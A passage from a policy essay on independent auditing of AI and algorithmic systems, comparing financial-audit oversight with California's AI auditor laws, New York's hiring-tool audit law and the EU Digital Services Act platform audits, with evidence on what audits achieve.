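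An AI provider could deceive an assessor in much the same way, by documenting one model and selling another. The AI Act lets notified bodies run their own tests and, as a last resort, examine the model's internals. A body could use these powers to catch the switch, but it would repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake if it read only the quality manual. The provider chooses and pays the body, and might prefer the less thorough check.

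### Inspecting the auditors' work

After Enron, the US Congress stopped relying on accountants to supervise one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors pick particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work.

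Inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. A weak audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false.

A natural experiment suggests that inspecting auditors improves their audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors had clients listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways, but Lamoreaux found no gap in reporting between the two groups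 of auditors before the inspections began.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that audit firms heavily criticised for their checks of internal controls later gave more adverse opinions on those controls. The increase came among clients whose accounts were misstated, so the auditors had become more accurate, not just harsher. Their fees also rose, which suggests they were doing more work. Together with the Gujarat experiment, this is fairly good evidence that auditors do better work when someone might check it.

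Inspectors have to keep their plans secret. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board intended to inspect. KPMG staff then reworked the files for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An auditor that knows what the regulator will inspect can prepare for it, just as a developer can if it learns an auditor's test questions.

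California's law includes no such power, but it does require auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so a later law could let the agency recheck a random sample of their files. This would probably improve audits more than a longer registration form would.

### Whether to license auditors now

Business groups argue that licensing is premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both California laws, arguing that national and international standards were still developing, and that OpenAI supported them. TechNet, another industry group, warned that developers could face a different definition of best practice in every state.

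Licensing rules written too early could do harm. If a state had licensed auditors in 2022, it might have required experience with fairness statistics and excluded the people who now know how to test a language model for dangerous abilities. Auditors whose licences depend on using "widely recognised" methods have little reason to try better methods. Strict entry rules also favour large firms, which, once licensed, benefit from keeping the requirements high.

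Evidence from financial auditing only partly supports this worry. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. These firms tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from the firms that replaced them. In AI, though, some of the best evaluators are small nonprofits, so a rule that drives out small organisations might remove them.

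Waiting also does harm, because anyone can call themselves an AI auditor in the meantime and sell reassurance to customers who cannot judge it. It can also delay the audits. When business groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and rules of professional conduct. The Assembly committee's analysis concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to compulsory audits. California lawmakers had proposed several such audits and then removed them from bills. Some of the same groups then opposed the framework. If the profession will not mature until somebody has to buy audits, a state that waits for it to mature before regulating auditors will get neither regulation nor a mature profession.

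In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government considered professional certification, certification of audit methods and accreditation of audit firms. It favoured starting with the profession, partly because the standards that accreditation depends on were still immature. It planned to bring together interested bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a skills framework that could support certification or registration. It also promised £11 million for new assurance tools. A voluntary code will not stop a bad auditor from trading, but it is easy to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

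The arguments for waiting apply mainly to tests of technical competence, since nobody yet knows which methods will last, and hardly apply to rules on honesty. Whatever the technology, an auditor should not examine its own work, be paid according to the result or claim to have run tests it never ran. A state can enforce these rules now and recheck a sample of audits to check compliance. It can add exams or licences one field at a time, starting with fields where measurement is settled enough for examiners to mark an answer wrong, such as the selection rates of hiring tools.

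## What happens after an audit finds a problem

A private auditor can report a fault but usually cannot make anyone fix it, so a finding can lapse if nobody acts on it. If an audit shows that a hiring tool selects women at two-thirds the rate of men, for example, the vendor can correct the tool without telling anyone. The auditor or the vendor can also publish the result, or take it to a regulator that may ban the tool or fine the vendor. Rejected applicants may eventually receive compensation.

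| Outcome | Who has to act | How the finding can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Private correction | The vendor's managers | They dispute the result or postpone the repair |
| Publication | The auditor or the vendor | The contract forbids it, or nobody pays attention |
| Report to a regulator | The auditor, the vendor or a complainant | No law requires a report, or the regulator lacks the staff to follow it up |
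| Order to stop using the system | A regulator or a court | The regulator lacks the power, or the evidence does not prove a breach |
| Penalty | A regulator or a court | The vendor treats the fine as a cost of doing business |
| Compensation | The vendor, a court or the government | Applicants do not know that the tool harmed them, or cannot prove it |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that when a system is thoroughly audited before release, the developer often corrects the faults before the public hears of them. The known cases may therefore understate the benefits of audits. But an outsider cannot tell whether a developer quietly fixed a problem or its managers ignored the report. California's AB 1405 allows either outcome, because it requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee.

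A regulator with the necessary powers could stop a firm from using a system until the firm fixes the fault. The DRCF cautioned that this would depend on how much the suspension would harm people who rely on the system. An employer whose hiring software is suspended can read applications by hand for a month, but a hospital may have no substitute for the software that schedules its operations.

### What publication achieves

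The best-known test of publishing an audit's results followed Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It measured how often software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (the seller of Face++) misjudged the gender of a person in a photograph. Its test set included far more women and people with darker skin than most others at the time. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, then identified all three publicly in February 2018.

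*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
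| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

In 2018 all five products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin, but the error rate for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies.

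This is reasonably good evidence that naming companies works, but the study was not a randomised experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The study also cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of the private warning two months earlier, although companies probably take a warning more seriously when publication is likely to follow.

The companies' accounts of their repairs were not always reliable. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned a confidence of at least 99%. A repair can also cause new harm. To improve its software, IBM built a more varied dataset from photographs on Flickr, but the site's users had not agreed to let their photographs be used for face recognition.

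In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked at a much wider range of audits. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined selected work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. Only some of the audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a fine or a ban. The paper gives no success rate, and its evidence could not support one, because many effects appear years later or go unrecorded.

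Audits by journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. They also contributed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Facebook to stop using an audience-targeting tool for housing advertisements. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and the effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear or unstated.

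The comparison probably overstates how effective journalists are, since Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent newsrooms but hundreds of ordinary academic papers. Consultancies may also achieve changes that their contracts bar them from disclosing. Still, Birhane and colleagues plausibly argue that audits had more effect when they named a particular target and made a specific demand, whereas many academics aimed mainly to publish a paper. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms mentioned accountability.

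A complaint to a regulator can bring about a change that an audit has not. HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator. ORCAA's audit had not covered the face analysis.

Publicity also has little effect on a company that sees nothing to be ashamed of. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes an audit of the flight-booking system that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. The system listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. American's president told Congress that this preference was the competitive reason for building the system, and it took regulation to address the bias.

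Newer research shows why the effect of an audit is hard to measure. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits of the platform and found significantly different results. If TikTok had announced a repair in between, a before-and-after comparison might have credited the repair with a change that would have happened anyway. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most audits still happen only once, and presents a system that repeatedly tests how models from OpenAI and DeepSeek moderate content. A stronger test of the effect of publishing audit results would repeatedly measure both named and unnamed companies, starting well before the names came out.

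### Public or confidential reports

Publishing audit reports lets outsiders check the auditor as well as the firm. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) compared published audits of large online platforms and found significant inconsistencies in the auditors' approaches and conclusions. Nobody outside the platforms and their regulators could have made this comparison if the reports had been confidential. A public report can also give people evidence that a system harmed them and warn other developers about a fault their own products may share.

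The arguments for keeping audit findings secret concern candour and security. Engineers may be less frank with an auditor if they expect their words to be published, and firms may give the auditor less access. Publishing a detailed account of how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards would also help attackers until the developer fixed the weaknesses. Business groups in California want auditors to have a duty of confidentiality unless the law requires disclosure.

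These are good reasons to withhold some details or delay publication, but weaker reasons to hide an auditor's overall conclusion, because a reader can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to break it.

Gender Shades followed a compromise used in computer security, where researchers warn a company privately, give it time to respond, and then publish the flaw with the company's reply. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix, and the prospect of publication pushes it to act. This works less well when nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

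Redaction is another compromise, but a company that redacts its own report can pass off embarrassing facts as trade secrets. As a check on this, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that an independent evaluator read the full version of a developer's risk report and publish a review. The evaluator would state whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

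Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would no longer have to rely on the developer alone. The proposal's value would depend on what the contract allows the evaluator to publish, and Anthropic has reportedly sought considerable control over what its own evaluators may publish.

The DRCF's confidential database would let auditors share findings with regulators without making them public. But contributions would be voluntary, and a firm whose auditor has found a serious breach has the most reason to withhold the report, particularly if the regulator can use it as evidence. If the regulator promises not to use it, officials may know about a harm and be unable to act.

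Compulsory reporting avoids the first problem. Under the draft federal bill of June 2026, the centre that received the audit results would refer possible violations to the Attorney General. It would publish only combined findings, so the public would learn how common a problem was but not which company had it.

### What an audit should do to legal liability

A firm might be more willing to be audited if a good result protected it in court. California's lawmakers considered three versions of this idea in SB 813, which covers independent verification organizations.

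| Version | Effect on a lawsuit over injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| Draft of March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took due care, until it finds evidence to the contrary |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

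Supporters of the first version wanted to encourage safety before anyone was hurt. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that this version would have rewarded cooperation and early action instead of relying on lawsuits, and made the law more predictable for developers. Another argument for some protection is that an audit creates a record of known faults, which an injured person could later use in court. A firm that fears this may avoid an audit or buy one from a law firm. Birhane and colleagues found a law firm that marketed much of its work as "privileged and confidential".

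The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March draft of the bill, the family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death. This protection from liability would also have encouraged companies not to investigate their own products, since a company that knew less was harder to accuse of intentional harm.

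Some invented numbers show how protection weakens the incentive to make repairs. Suppose a known flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident with $50 million in damages, and the developer can remove it for $1 million. If w is the chance that the victims would win in court, leaving the flaw in place costs the developer, on average,

0.10 × $50 million × w = $5 million × w

A developer that considers only this cost will repair the flaw if w is above 20%. With w at 60%, the expected damages are $3 million and the repair is worthwhile. If certification cuts w to 10%, the expected damages fall to $500,000 and the repair is no longer worthwhile. Complete immunity removes this incentive.

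The calculation assumes that the developer knows about the flaw. Protection could still make people safer if it led many firms to commission audits that found unknown flaws, and if auditors refused to certify a product until the firm had fixed them. But the committee feared that certifiers would compete by lowering their standards. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

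The presumption in the second version was much weaker than immunity, because it covered only developers and an injured person could overcome it with evidence. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed less in court than its critics feared. Evidence of carelessness could still be difficult to find, because the developer would hold most of it.

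Lawmakers eventually removed the presumption. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards, and the final law is close to that view. According to the text in GovBuddy, the relevant fact is that an audit took place. A developer could therefore use a thorough audit to show that it was careful, while an injured person could use the same report to show that the developer had been warned. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable.

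This seems a better default than a shield, at least while nobody knows how often AI auditors are right. If lawmakers want to offer protection, they could limit it to the risks the auditor examined and end it as soon as the firm learns of a new danger. The company in the self-driving example would then have lost its protection before the accident.

### Leniency for firms that report themselves

The DRCF suggested that regulators could reduce fines, or enforce the rules less strictly, for firms that disclose harmful results from their own systems. This would give a firm a reason to show the regulator an unfavourable audit report instead of hiding it.

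The reduction in the fine needed to persuade a firm to report itself depends on how likely the firm is to be caught. Suppose an audit reveals a breach that carries a fine of £1 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it independently. Staying silent costs the firm £100,000 on average, so a firm that cares only about the fine will report itself if the reduction is more than 90%. If the chance of discovery is 50%, a reduction of just over half is enough. Leniency therefore works best alongside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, or a duty on auditors to report serious breaches, like the duty on experts who review banks for the FCA.

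Competition authorities also offer leniency to members of price-fixing cartels, who have a strong reason to confess because another member may do so first. A firm with a biased hiring tool has less reason to confess, because it usually has no accomplice who could report it. Too much leniency may lead firms to spend less on prevention. A regulator could require the firm to report promptly, repair the system and compensate anyone it harmed before reducing the fine.

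### Getting redress to the people harmed

A Dutch case shows how a finding can lead to compensation and how long that can take. From 2012, the student finance agency DUO used an algorithm to help choose which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for living away from home. The algorithm assigned a higher risk to vocational students and considered how close students lived to their parents. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives* explains that students of non-Western origin were more likely to live near their parents, so DUO checked them more often even though the algorithm did not use their origin.

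In June 2023 journalists reported that lawyers had handled 376 cases for students accused of fraud, and that the student had ethnic minority roots in 97% of them. Students who hire lawyers may not be typical, so the finding justified further investigation but did not prove bias. The education minister commissioned an audit from the accounting firm PwC, and DUO commissioned one from the foundation Algorithm Audit. PwC confirmed the journalists' finding. Ad Valvas reports that Algorithm Audit then obtained official statistics on students' backgrounds, which showed that the problem was slightly worse than people had thought.

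The government apologised, and in November 2024 it set aside €61 million to refund about 10,000 students, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). The same month, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken data protection law. In 2026 the government added compensation of €500 for some 12,000 students whom inspectors had visited, and €2,000 for 10,000 who had lost grants or faced other sanctions, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. The expected cost is €80 million. Students who think they lost more can submit evidence and ask for a larger sum.

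This scheme came almost three years after the journalists' report, and DUO had already used the algorithm for 11 years. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the agency knew whom it had accused and how much money it had taken from them, and the government accepted that it was liable.

Rejected job applicants are in a weaker position. If the hiring tool described earlier had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected 20 more women, but the audit cannot identify which 20 of the 160 rejected. If all 160 had the same chance, each lost a 12.5% chance of selection. None of them could show that she would probably have been selected without the bias, although as a group they lost 20 places. A collective claim could divide the compensation among them.

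Critics cited by the DRCF say that UK data protection law provides remedies for individuals but not for groups. It gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions and to receive meaningful information about the logic behind them, but they can use these rights only if they know that software made the decision. The DRCF found no clear way for the public or campaign groups to challenge algorithmic decisions more generally.

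One of the DRCF's suggestions was a "super-complaint" that would let the public trigger a regulator's review of a system. Individual applicants would then not have to prove their own cases. The DRCF warned that complaints could be too vague to act on unless firms also had to disclose more about their systems. It also wanted regulators to cooperate, so that someone harmed by an algorithm would not have to work out which regulator was responsible.

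## What mandatory audits have produced in New York and the European Union

New York City has required employers to audit some hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since August 2023. The two regimes differ most in who decides whether an audit is required. New York employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, while in the EU the European Commission names the companies that must be audited.

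### New York's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 covers any "automated employment decision tool". This means software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

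The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The summary must show these ratios, the number of people in each group and the source of the data.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The city relied on publicity, and the lawsuits it might bring, to discourage biased tools.

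*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules also do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses the omission. Employers can share an audit based on a vendor's pooled data, which may hide a disparity at one employer. The required tests do not cover age or disability. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of groups, the metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's difficulties. They work for Eticas, a company that has built software to help employers comply.

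The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations, if detected, could cost an employer more than $500,000.

### Why so few audits appeared

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined compliance with the law from a job applicant's position. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

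The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might use it but believe the law does not apply, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the missing report is evidence of neither compliance nor a breach.

The city made the middle explanation much more likely when it wrote its detailed rules in 2023. Under these rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Suppose a retailer's software scores 10,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 500 applications. The retailer might say that the score counts for no more than the interview, and conclude that it needs no audit. The department could reply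 that the retailer rejected 9,500 applicants on the score alone. But the department would first have to find out that the software existed, and the retailer has also decided that it need not publish the notice that would have revealed this.

Employers' discretion may also make the published results look better than the results overall. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.80. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 of the tools score below 0.80. If half of the 70 employers with good results publish them, but only two of the 30 with bad results do, the public sees 37 audits. Even if each of these is accurate, together they understate how common low ratios are, at 5% instead of 30%.

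Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four different roles that were all called "auditor".

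Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and auditors would profit from a broader law. But the interviews offer a plausible explanation for why the students, in their independent count, found few published audits.

### An audit of the regulator

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 he reported that it was "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in those two years.

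The most useful finding comes from a check that resembles a back-check. After the department reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Both groups applied the same law, so its wording cannot explain the difference.

Better reviews would still miss employers that hide their use of AI. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. New York's weak enforcement let some visible breaches pass. Separately, the narrow definition lets an unknown number of employers go unnoticed, quite possibly within the law.

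The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. More inspections should catch more of the visible breaches, but the study will not by itself change who has to be audited.

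### How the EU's platform audits work

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of the same large platforms and search engines that must share data with researchers, including Facebook, TikTok, Booking.com and Wikipedia. Auditors check whether these services meet duties that range from providing clear terms of service to handling complaints. Several of the duties concern algorithms, such as those that recommend posts or remove illegal ones.

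The EU's audit rules are about to cover general-purpose AI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Its first audit report is due a year after those duties begin to apply, and the company must publish the report within three months of receiving it, so the public should see it by about the end of March 2028.

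The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must have expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms. The platform must provide all relevant data, open its premises and answer the auditor's questions.

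For each duty, the auditor must aim for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants offer. The auditor then gives one of three opinions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks about the platform's benchmarks or suggests minor improvements. "Negative" means it did not comply. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) also quotes a requirement that an auditor whose opinion is not positive recommend specific measures and a timetable.

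The platform has a month to respond with an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. The public can read the audit and the response, although the platform may remove confidential or dangerous details. The European Commission tells platforms to mark each cut visibly and justify it to the regulators. These duties go much further than New York's, where the employer need only publish a summary and no one has to fix the problems an audit finds.

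### Three rounds of reports

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports. The table combines KPMG's figures with details from Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) and Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

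| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23, with those of Temu and XNXX missing | Some still unpublished on 1 December |
| Auditors | EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 services; FTI Consulting audited X | Of the first 19 services, only AliExpress and X changed auditor; X moved to BDO | FTI audited Pornhub |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 or 18, depending on the count | 19 | No total yet |
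| Opinions on individual duties | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative | No total yet |
| Duties that platforms often failed | Processing reports of illegal content (36% negative); publishing figures on disputes and suspensions (36%) | Telling people what happened to content they reported (43%); suspending people who misuse the reporting system (25%) | Protecting minors, in Pornhub's case |
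| Duties that auditors declined to judge | Managing risks at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, among others | Ten duties at X; 18% of conclusions on identifying risks | No total yet |

The two counts for 2024 come from KPMG's later chart and from Compact's *From regulation to reality*, which classed 18 of the 19 reports as negative. The difference hardly matters, because the overall opinion tells readers very little. One negative opinion on any duty makes the whole report negative. If a platform had 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, its chance of passing them all would be

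0.94^75 ≈ 1%

A platform with one late notification and a platform with 20 serious failures therefore get the same overall opinion. That opinion also depends on the auditor. X received no negative opinion on any duty in 2025, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating ten duties. For the same reason, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

The opinions on individual duties are more informative. Auditors were most likely to fail platforms on duties they could check against a record, such as whether a user who reported illegal content received a decision. They seldom failed platforms on the Act's central duties, which are to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" a platform creates, for example to children or elections. In 2025, auditors' opinions on identifying risks were negative in only 5% of cases and positive with comments in 45%.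 In another 18%, auditors reached no conclusion.

### Why the auditors found so little

According to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY usually copied the text of the law into its report on Facebook as the audit criterion and added Meta's own definition of any vague term. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. EY did not challenge that definition, so it checked only whether Facebook followed its own rule.

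This approach can miss faults that any user could see. The Act entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Facebook and Instagram offered one but did not remember the user's choice, and EY did not report this as a problem. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice.

Auditors also did little testing of algorithms. In a narrow technical check, EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code to confirm that its recommendation system used the main factors that Google had disclosed. But EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommendation systems in 2025, but this offers limited reassurance because the duties in that category mainly concern what platforms tell users and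 which options they offer. Harm from recommendations falls under the risk duties.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) shows that an audit may fully test only some of the requirements it covers. Of the 75 requirements in the report, BDO did not judge ten because of the Commission's investigations. For another 14, X reported no relevant cases in the ten-month period, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. That left 51 requirements to test more fully. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such users, and an auditor could have looked for them in X's moderation records.

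BDO also accepts responsibility for its opinions only to X and says that only X and the regulators should use the report, even though the law requiring it was meant to inform the public.

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. These practices should be among the easiest to audit, since auditors can check the published figures against the platforms' records.

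### Where the auditors stopped and the Commission went on

The Commission has investigated many of the same platforms, so its conclusions can be compared with the auditors'. By December 2026 its fines under the Act had reached €870 million, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). It had also made preliminary findings of a breach, most recently against TikTok in November (European Commission, 2026).

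| Platform | What the Commission did | What the auditor concluded on similar duties |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising library and researchers' access to data | BDO declined to judge them in 2025 |
| AliExpress | Fined it €550 million in 2026 over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products | KPMG declined to judge its handling of risks in 2024 |
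| Temu | Fined it €200 million | Temu had published no audit by December 2025 |
| TikTok | Accepted binding commitments on its advertising library in 2025 | KPMG declined to judge the library in 2024 |
| Facebook | Found in October 2025, provisionally, that users had too much difficulty reporting illegal content and challenging decisions | EY declined to judge the main duties on both in 2024 |
| Stripchat | Opened an investigation in May 2025 into its protection of minors | Its auditor gave a fully positive report in 2025 |

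For most of these platforms, the auditors gave no opinion, so they did not disagree with the Commission. This is because the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, has a policy advising auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

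The stated reason is weak because an auditor's opinion always rests on the evidence the auditor could obtain, and someone else may always know more. Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. EY also stated that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY could not cite a lack of access. The policy removes independent scrutiny from the duties that a regulator has reason to worry about.

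FTI showed in 2024 that an auditor could judge a matter the Commission was already investigating. It gave negative opinions on how X managed risks, finding that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising contributed to them. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but could not produce it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, which followed the industry group's policy and gave no opinion. The Act permits a change of auditor, and X may have had other reasons for it. But as a result, the new audit no longer included a negative opinion, and X did not have to show that it had fixed anything.

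Stripchat is the only platform in the table whose auditor and regulator may disagree. The regulator's investigation does not prove a breach, so the auditor's positive report may turn out to be right. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, was stricter. Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger their privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir report.

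### Ritual, audit-washing or a slow start

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that poor audits can lead to audit-washing, which, like greenwashing, gives a company a reputation it has not earned. An inadequate audit may be worse than none, because people stop looking for the problems it missed. They argued that an audit law must specify who conducts the audit, what the auditor examines, for what purpose and by what standard.

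Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann applied a related criticism to the DSA in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, months before the first reports appeared. They expected large accounting firms to bring their standard routines, and warned that more ambitious methods from research might be lost. Their concern is less about deception than about ritual audits, in which everyone performs the required steps and files the required documents but nobody learns whether the platform is safe.

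Defenders reply that the first rounds of any audit regime will be rough, because companies have to create records that did not exist and auditors have to learn a new field. They add that the reports give regulators a starting point. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which draws on KPMG's analysis, argues that the second round showed measurable improvements in compliance.

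There is some evidence that platforms fix the problems auditors find. The share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, and the number of negative opinions about online marketplaces' checks on their traders fell from seven to three. The first audit of X found that a form for EU authorities did not lead to the right links, and X (2024) reported that it had fixed the fault. Some negative opinions describe problems that no longer exist, and the audit of Google Play (Google, 2025) has a separate category for failures the company had corrected by the end of the period. The audits have also revealed undisclosed platform rules, such as Facebook's threshold of seven violations.

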